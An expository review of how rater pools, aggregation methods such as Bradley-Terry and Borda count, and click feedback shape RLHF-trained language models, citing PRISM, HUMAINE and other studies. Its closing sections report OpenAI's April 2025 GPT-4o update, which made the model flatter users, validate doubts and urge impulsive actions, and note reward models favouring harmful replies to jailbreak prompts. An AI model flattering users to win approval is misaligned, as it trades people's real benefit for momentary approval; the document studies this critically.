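The hiring platform, the vendor and the country affect who supplies preference data. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) notes that American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. Language restricts the pool further. A developer who hires English speakers to judge English conversations, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, learns little about how well the model serves people who write to it in Swahili.

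Some people who are hired as raters may still be missing from the results. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of raters who abandon a task and raters the developer excludes for failing attention checks. People may also decline to rate very sensitive content. If those most upset by a response are the most likely to stop, the remaining ratings will make the response look milder than it is.

Screening for agreement is especially risky because it selects people by the very judgement the developer wants to measure. OpenAI's agreement threshold for InstructGPT's raters is one form of it. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose an automated form for ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. They would generate the two responses with models of different strength and model each user's choices as

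$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here μ is the share of comparisons the stronger model should win, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. If μ is 0.7, users with an η of 1 should pick the stronger model 70 percent of the time, and users with an η of 0 should pick it 50 percent of the time. The developer then trains only on the choices of users with a high η.

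But a careful user may like the weaker model's style, or ask questions that it handles well. That user might also pick the stronger model half the time, and the filter would discard them as careless. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume μ is the same for every user. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples, but then the labellers' tastes would determine which users count as attentive. If the assumption fails, they suggest sorting users into groups, which would reduce the problem if the groups captured the relevant tastes.

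Developers have good reason to remove careless ratings, though screening raters does not always change the result, as in the test with InstructGPT's unscreened raters. A safer filter would test for carelessness directly, for example by showing a rater the same pair twice in a different order. It would be safer because someone with unusual tastes can pass that test.

### Whether a different pool changes the result

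*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) made it much easier to study who the raters are by linking each score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. They held 8,011 conversations with language models, often on controversial topics, and scored 68,371 exchanges without any guidelines on what makes a good response. Other researchers have since used the dataset to test whether a different rater pool produces a different model.

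*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a larger study, which compared how different groups rank finished models. The study, a project of the research recruitment company Prolific called HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people from two countries in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three exchanges, and then said which was better or called a tie. The study covered 28 models and adjusted the overall ranking to match the two countries' censuses.

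The ranking depended more on raters' age than on their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6 percent chance of being the best model, and first among the older groups in both countries. A developer who used a pool of young Americans to choose between these two models would therefore have picked the one that older people liked less.

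Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preferences could move one of them several places. Chance also shifts ranks within each group, but because the groups were of similar size, it is unlikely to explain why age shifted ranks about twice as much as ethnicity did. On the other hand, HUMAINE may understate the effect of age, because every participant came from Prolific. People over 55 who do paid online studies may be more like young participants than other people their age are.

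HUMAINE provides less evidence about safety than about general appeal. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. Either the models were similarly safe or, as Petrova and colleagues suspect, ordinary conversations rarely give people enough to judge by. If a conversation doesn't bring out a quality, the ratings can't show whether groups judge it differently.

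In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether the rater pool changes what a model learns. They used sortition, the lottery with demographic quotas that organisers use to choose members of citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM raters, they drew a panel of 145 that matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's. For a third version, they used everyone's preferences but weighted each rater by their chance of being picked for a panel.

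The models were compared against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. The panel-trained model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8 percent of the time, while the weighted version beat that same model only 52.0 percent of the time. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

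The choice of pool clearly changed the trained model, but better representation probably doesn't explain most of the 61.8 percent. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representation were the main cause, weighting should have produced much of the same gain, although the proof covers only the objective, not the finished model. The panel-trained model also beat one trained on 230 Americans from PRISM's census-matched sample, winning 57.6 percent of the time. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, so it would be surprising if the panel represented American opinion better than that sample did.

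The main experiments used only one panel, so the panel model may have done well by chance. Training also differed. Each model received the same number of updates, but the panel had a tenth as much data, so the panel model went through its data about 20 times and the full-pool model twice. When Sana and colleagues retrained the panel model with fewer updates, it still ranked first. Training on several panels, and on random groups of the same size, would help separate the effect of representation from chance. Human judges would also be more convincing than GPT-5.2, whose own biases may affect its rankings.

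### Evidence that demographics matter little

Other evidence suggests that differences between demographic groups of raters are often small. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas. Ten people judged each dilemma, choosing between an action that expressed a trait, such as impulsiveness, and one that did not. In one dilemma, a traveller has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule.

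Group averages were similar. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42 percent of the time. The largest gap by nationality was on emotion regulation (50 percent for England and 46 percent for the United States). The largest gap by age was six points, on empathy, and men and women differed by no more than two points on any trait.

The four-point gap between the English and the Americans is tiny compared with the variation between individual choices. When people choose each of two actions about equally often, the variance is about 0.25. The gap accounts for roughly 0.0004 of that, or less than 0.2 percent. If the gap were the same in every dilemma, knowing a rater's nationality would be almost useless for predicting their answer to a dilemma about emotion regulation.

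That condition matters because averages can hide differences that cancel out. Older people might recommend more restraint than younger people at work and less within the family, yet have the same average. Taubenfeld and colleagues report averages for each trait and do not break down the variation within each dilemma. Each dilemma had ten raters, which is too few to compare groups. The raters were also mainly American and British, so the results are poor evidence about countries whose norms differ more.

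HUMAINE and the dilemma study are compatible because a small difference in taste between groups can change the winner when two models are close. If a model wins 51 percent of comparisons with one group of raters and 47 percent with another, the choice of group determines whether it wins or loses, even though the gap is no larger than the one on emotion regulation. The same gap would make no practical difference to InstructGPT, which won 85 percent of comparisons against GPT-3.

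Premise 3, that results depend on the features in which raters differ from the population, therefore needs to be narrower than critics of small rater pools often make it. For Britain and the United States, there is good evidence that age affects which of several similar chatbots people prefer. The evidence for ethnicity and politics is weaker, and large average differences between demographic groups seem unlikely in everyday advice. These findings make it less likely that an unrepresentative pool will reverse a large result, but they do not rule out selection on traits that nobody recorded, as happened at Opower. They also weaken the case for demographic quotas, because balancing a panel on age and sex will change little if those traits predict little about people's answers.

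### Why a million clicks may be worth 400

Developers can avoid hiring raters by collecting clicks from millions of users, who know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. However, users decide whether to click, and even a very slight link between that decision and their opinion can make most of the data useless.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. If a share *f* of the population responds, the average in the sample differs from the average in the population by

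$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{y}_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether they respond. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about σ/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

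Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 1 percent of them each give it one rating. If the correlation ρ is 0.005, the effective sample size is (0.01/0.99) × 40,000, or about 404, so the million ratings are about as accurate as ratings from 400 users chosen at random. Meng estimated a correlation about this small in a large survey of the 2016 American presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice.

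A small difference in click rates is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose half the users are satisfied, and that 1.05 percent of the satisfied users click compared with 0.95 percent of the dissatisfied. Satisfied users will then make up 52.5 percent of those who click, although they are only 50 percent of all users. A million random ratings would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, so the developer would be extremely confident in a figure that is wrong by 50 standard errors. Some users also rate many conversations, and this clustering makes the nominal count of ratings even more misleading.

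Adding users would not solve the problem. If the chatbot reached a billion users and the same share responded with the same bias, it would collect ten million ratings, but the effective sample size would still be about 404. Raising the response rate to 10 percent would increase the effective sample size to about 4,400 if ρ stayed the same. Reducing ρ has an even stronger effect, because halving it quadruples the effective sample size.

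The formula implies a smaller error when comparing two versions. If the developer randomly assigns users to versions, and satisfied users in both groups are slightly more likely to click, both scores will be too high by similar amounts and the difference between them will be nearly right. This doesn't hold if one version changes who responds, for example by asking for feedback more warmly. A separate problem, which became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, is that clicks may not measure anything worth improving.

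A developer can't estimate ρ from the ratings alone, because they come only from users who responded. Meng could calculate it for the election survey because the actual result became known afterwards. A chatbot developer won't get a count of every user's opinion, and so needs another source of information about the users who didn't respond.

### Reweighting and doubly robust estimation

Reweighting counts some raters more than others so that the pool matches the population. HUMAINE used a version of this to match its rankings to the censuses. In the invented example below, a pool contains too many people under 50, who like the model more than older people do.

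| Age | Share of pool | Share of users | Weight | Approval in pool | True approval among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 50 and over | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 60% | 45% |

Unweighted approval in the pool is 72 percent. Weighting each group by its share of users divided by its share of the pool lowers the estimate to 66 percent. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on fewer people. With these weights, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 727 equally weighted ones.

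The true figure in this example is 55.5 percent, so reweighting has removed little more than a third of the error. The older people in the pool are unusual for their age, perhaps because they are more comfortable with technology, and giving them more weight doesn't make them representative of older users. Sana and colleagues' weighting has the same limitation, and so does Allcott's, which barely changed the Opower forecast.

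Doubly robust estimation adds a second model as insurance. Guerdan and colleagues train one model to predict how a person would rate a response, using the person's traits, the content and the opinion of an AI judge told to act like someone with those traits. A second model estimates the weights, including a correction for raters who drop out. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat{\alpha}_j\,(y_j - \hat{\mu}_j)$$

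The first term averages the predicted ratings μ̂ over *N*ₜ cases from the target population. The second uses the weights α̂ to average the prediction errors for the *N*ₛ cases in the pool, where *y* is the actual rating.

In the example, a poor prediction model might predict 70 percent approval for everyone, which is 10 points too low for younger raters and 10 too high for older ones. With the right weights, the second term is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.75 × 10, or −4 points, which corrects the estimate to 66 percent. If the prediction model had been right about both groups in the pool, its errors would average zero and bad weights would do no harm. The method therefore works if either the prediction model or the weighting model is good. Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated data, some of it built from PRISM, and found that its confidence intervals stayed reliable under more severe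 sampling bias than those of existing methods.

Even so, it would give 66 percent here, not 55.5. The method assumes that people in the pool rate content the same way as people in the population with the same recorded traits. A developer therefore can't use it to correct for unrecorded traits, such as trust in technology or willingness to rate for pay. Weighting also can't represent a group with no members in the pool. If a developer removed raters for disagreeing with the researchers, their absence is particularly hard to correct for, because each rater's chance of staying depended on the ratings themselves, and the similar people who stayed are more likely to agree with the researchers.

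Random selection accounts for unrecorded traits as well as recorded ones. Most AI developers have a list of their account holders, so they can draw a random sample more easily than Opower could recruit random utilities. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all answered, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, smaller than the 2.5-point error in the million clicks. Many users will not answer at first, so the developer would have to spend money on reminders and payments to reach them, much as Allcott recommends extra effort to recruit reluctant sites. The developer could then estimate ρ by comparing the sample's answers with the clicks, and use the estimate to judge how far to trust the next million clicks.

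## How averaging hides disagreement between groups

Raters disagree even in a perfectly representative pool, and standard RLHF combines their answers into a single score for each response. How it combines them affects which users the finished model serves well.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose raters choose response A over response B in 60 percent of comparisons. Every rater may be unsure and pick A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of raters may always pick A while the other 40 percent always pick B. If each rater answers once and anonymously, these two situations produce the same data. Agreement rates between raters, such as the 72.6 percent among InstructGPT's contractors, can't distinguish them, because two different raters would agree 52 percent of the time in both situations. The developer would have to ask the same people again. Unsure raters would repeat their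 first answer only 52 percent of the time, while committed raters would always repeat it.

In a small, uniform pool, disagreement between groups looks like noise. If only 2 of 40 raters belong to the group that prefers B, B will win about 5 percent of comparisons, and a developer could easily dismiss those as careless mistakes. If that group makes up 40 percent of users, its choices are too common to be careless mistakes, and they will follow a pattern because the same people will choose similarly on related prompts.

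Standard methods treat conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This works well when raters mostly agree. Many developers go further and reduce several ratings of the same pair to a majority vote before training.

There is some evidence that reward models do worse where people disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) compared a popular reward model's predictions with three annotators' guesses of how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs of responses. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The size of this gap is uncertain because the votes were guesses and only 44 prompts had a single correct answer.

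### What a single score rewards

InstructGPT's reward model is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which remains the usual choice for RLHF. It models the chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the score given to each response and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so only the difference between the two scores matters.

If everyone had the same tastes and differed only through random error, fitting this model to enough comparisons would recover the shared scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what happens when tastes differ. The fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the others. With *m* responses, and raters who compare every pair equally often,

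$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons that *a* wins against *b*. The reason is that, at the best fit, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

for every response *a*, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, and the response that wins most often therefore gets the highest score. Nothing in the calculation measures how much anyone benefits from a win.

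In the invented example below, 60 percent of people slightly prefer A and 40 percent strongly prefer B. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and everyone always picks their favourite.

| | Share of people | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average benefit | | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Win rate | | 60% | 40% |

A wins more comparisons, so its score is higher by about 0.41 points. The last step of RLHF can turn this small gap into a model that almost always gives A. In the standard formula, given by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e* raised to the product of the score gap and the strength of optimisation. If the untrained model gave A and B equally often, it would give A 60 percent of the time after training at a strength of 1 and 98 percent at a strength of 10. Always giving A instead of B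 leaves each member of the majority better off by 0.1 and each member of the minority worse off by 0.8.

A small pool can reverse the result by chance. If the developer picks 5 raters at random from this population, there is a 32 percent chance that most of them prefer B. With 41 raters the chance is about 10 percent, and with 101 it is about 2 percent. A larger random pool therefore makes training more likely to favour A, the response with the lower average benefit. Selective recruitment can also reverse the result, in a pool of any size.

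The example assumes that people always pick the option they prefer. If they choose less reliably when they care less, strong preferences have more influence on win rates. Suppose the minority almost always picks B. The majority, at 60 percent of raters, must then pick A about five times in six for A to reach half of all wins (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). If the majority prefers A only slightly and picks it 62 percent of the time, A wins about 38 percent of comparisons and training favours B.

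The ranking also depends on which other responses the raters saw. Suppose the developer adds C, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B, and raters again always pick the response they prefer. A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, so its Borda count is 60 percent. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its Borda count is 70 percent. Training now favours B, although nobody's preferences have changed and a majority still prefers A to either alternative. The majority could restore A by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters generally have this kind of incentive to misreport.

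Borda count tends to favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that divide people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", apart from any effect of safety training.

Averaging is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every response. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses. In their hypothetical case, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the money.

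### How much benefit can be lost

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If the majority in the example strongly preferred A and the minority only slightly preferred B, the win rates would not change, but A would have the higher average benefit.

Disagreement between groups is easier to account for when the developer knows which comparisons came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Pairs of comparisons from the same rater allow an approximate correction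 for differences between raters. If the developer knows how every type of user judges every pair of responses, these methods can find the model with the highest average benefit, but only by discarding all the response pairs on which the types disagree. To use those response pairs, the developer has to train separate reward models.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much benefit a method can lose. They define distortion as the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case. In the 60/40 example, the ratio is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. Their model has noisy choices, so that someone picks a response worth *u*₁ to them over one worth *u*₂ with probability σ(β(*u*₁ − *u*₂)). A higher β means more reliable choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

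$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this, provided that training may move the model as far as it likes from its starting point.

| β | Chance of picking the better response when benefits differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
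| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose β is 5 and 9 percent of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 91 percent get nothing from the special response and 0.04 from each of the others. The small group picks the special response over another 99 percent of the time, and the large group does so 45 percent of the time. The special response therefore wins about half its comparisons, as does every other response. The developer can't tell which one is special, although its average benefit is about two and a half times that of any other.

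Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in this model. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. It does not protect every minority, because it would also choose A in the 60/40 example.

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces this growth to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model produces. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. A developer who reuses comparisons of an older model's answers may have this mismatch. These results are all worst-case limits, so they don't measure how much benefit any real chatbot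 loses. They also concern averages, so a method with low distortion can still serve a small group badly.

### When all the candidate responses are alike

Raters can reveal a preference only if the responses they see differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether responses usually do. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions on which cultures vary: traditional or secular values, and an emphasis on security or self-expression. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two expressed opposite values, and one was balanced.

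People's choices varied widely within every country and centred on the balanced responses. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people had scores within the models' range. Some of the spread among people is chance, since each person's scores came from only about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, but chance does not explain why all the models leaned the same way.

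This matters for training because raters usually choose among a few responses from such models. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses included at least one that expressed traditional values. A grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four replies are secular, the person's choice will reflect something else, such as length. With a million more raters, developers could measure that other preference very precisely, but they still wouldn't learn whether raters wanted a reply that drew on their faith.

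Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on GPT-4o's choices of which response to a PRISM prompt better expressed a given value. With ordinary candidate responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original on that value only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", win rates rose to about 70 to 90 percent. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment is good evidence about what models can learn from each kind of data, but not about whether people would like the resulting models.

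The researchers used this way of generating candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement on a single prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can also look for consistent patterns in one person's choices.

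### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min RLHF trains a reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. In the 60/40 example, the model would give A 44 percent of the time and B 56 percent, leaving both groups with a benefit of 0.54. Always giving B would leave the majority with 0.5 and the minority with 0.9. Compared with that, max-min lowers the benefit to each member of the minority by 0.36 and raises it by 0.04 for each member of the majority.

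Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that comparisons reveal differences in benefit within a group but not which group is worse off. Adding 0.5 to both of the majority's benefits changes nobody's choices, but it makes the minority the worst-off group under any mix, so max-min always gives B. The developer therefore has to make an assumption about how to compare groups.

Max-min also needs enough data from each group. In a test on film reviews, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) found that the minority had to make up about 20 percent of the data before it fared roughly as well as the majority. A group that small would have only eight members in a pool of 40 raters. The paper's remedy assumes that groups share underlying tastes, such as a liking for correct answers, but weight them differently. The reward model learns the shared tastes from everyone's data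 and needs each group's own data only for the weights.

| Minority share of data | Film reviews: max-min | Film reviews: shared | Maths: max-min | Maths: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

*Average score for the minority. Max-min training on the true preferences gave 0.81 for film reviews and 0.41 for maths.*

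Sharing helped most when the minority was small, and did slightly worse than max-min on maths once the minority reached 15 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues used small models and artificial groups. In the film-review task, for example, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones. Real groups may have less in common, and a developer would first have to work out which group each person belongs to.

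### Personalisation and common standards

A developer can avoid the compromise by giving different people different responses. In the 60/40 example, giving everyone their favourite would raise the average benefit from 0.66, with the best single response, to 0.72. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that tailors responses to groups, which can overlap, using information such as account settings. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

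The groups have to predict people's tastes for this to help much. If they don't, the worst-case limit is the same as for a single model. Nationality and sex only weakly predicted answers to everyday dilemmas, so grouping people by those traits may help little. A model could instead learn from each user's own choices, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

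In some cases everyone should get the same answer. Even if 40 percent of users strongly want to hear that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the model should still tell them it is safe. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than personal taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

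This is a good argument for a common standard, but not for setting it by pooling everyone's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. A reward model trained only on harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful response 3.7 percent of the time. Training on both kinds of rating raised this to 25.1 percent, because harmful responses were often more helpful.

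The model trained only on harmlessness ratings was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of rating. It predicted a range of scores for each response, and they judged the response by the low end. This cut the rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The method is useful when nobody recorded which standard a rater was applying. A developer who has that record can train separate models for safety and helpfulness and decide openly how to combine them.

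## Approval in the moment and benefit over time

Every method of combining raters' preferences assumes that each rater had a preference. A score or a click may instead record an opinion the rater formed while answering, or a guess at what the instructions required. Even a firm preference for a response doesn't show that the response will benefit the person a month later.

### What a rating records

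A settled preference is one the rater held before seeing the question, such as a lasting dislike of long answers. The rater will probably express it again next week, even if the wording changes. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. It can be sincere, but a different wording or mood may reverse it.

A rating may also be a guess about what the task calls for. Raters are supposed to guess when their role is, in Coyne's terms, to extend the designers' judgement. A question like "Which best fits company policy?" invites such a guess, unlike "Which do you prefer?"

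One way to tell these apart is to ask the same person twice. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 cases in the PRISM data where this happened by chance, because the same person had scored two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of these pairs, or 20 percent, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the rest looked like careless reading.

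Those 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. Four fifths of the near-identical pairs received similar scores. Erratic scores for greetings also do little damage, because little depends on how a model greets people. The answer about Kanye West is more worrying because the same person could reasonably find it balanced or evasive, and many answers to questions about values are like that.

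Wording also affected judgements of harm. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. A lay reader could easily take the second request for an ordinary engineering question.

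The less consistent raters judged prompts less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency reflects a bias towards permissiveness as well as noise. But a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. It is unknown whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

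Repeating the question also can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can repeat their own answer every time. The developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

### Approval as a surrogate endpoint

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. It is useful only if a treatment's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the outcome.

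The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, is the standard warning. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave them either the drug or a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

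A rating is a surrogate for benefit, and it can fail in a similar way. Approval may go along with benefit across ordinary responses and then separate from it when a developer trains a model to win approval. As an invented example, let a response have quality *q* and flattery *s*, and suppose that

$$\text{approval} = q + s, \qquad \text{benefit} = q - \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

Suppose quality and flattery vary independently across existing responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Approval and benefit then have a correlation of 0.76, so a developer who checked would think approval an excellent guide to benefit. But if training raises quality by 0.5 and flattery by 2, approval rises by 2.5 and benefit falls by 0.5. The developer needed to check whether changes to the model that raise approval also raise benefit, which a correlation in existing data doesn't show. Without that check, even if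 a pilot perfectly predicted approval among all users, those users could still be worse off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and described what happened in two public accounts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

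OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

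Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Nothing in the launch process tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

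OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had changed the model's system prompt in response to early use, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This case suggests that enlarging a small rater pool may not fix its problems. The expert testers were few and unrepresentative, and they had absorbed OpenAI's guidelines, but they were closer to the truth than a much larger sample of real users. The users' clicks recorded whether they liked a reply, while the testers judged whether the model behaved as it should, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. A larger A/B test would have measured what users liked more precisely and made the release look even safer.

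The testers' success is only one case, though, and while some worried about tone and style, none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, those doubts are weak evidence against any one update.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also plans an opt-in early testing phase for some updates. The volunteers may differ from other users, as people who click feedback buttons do. They will also catch a problem like this one only if OpenAI asks them about more than whether they enjoy the update.

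### Ratings and consequences in experiments on sycophancy

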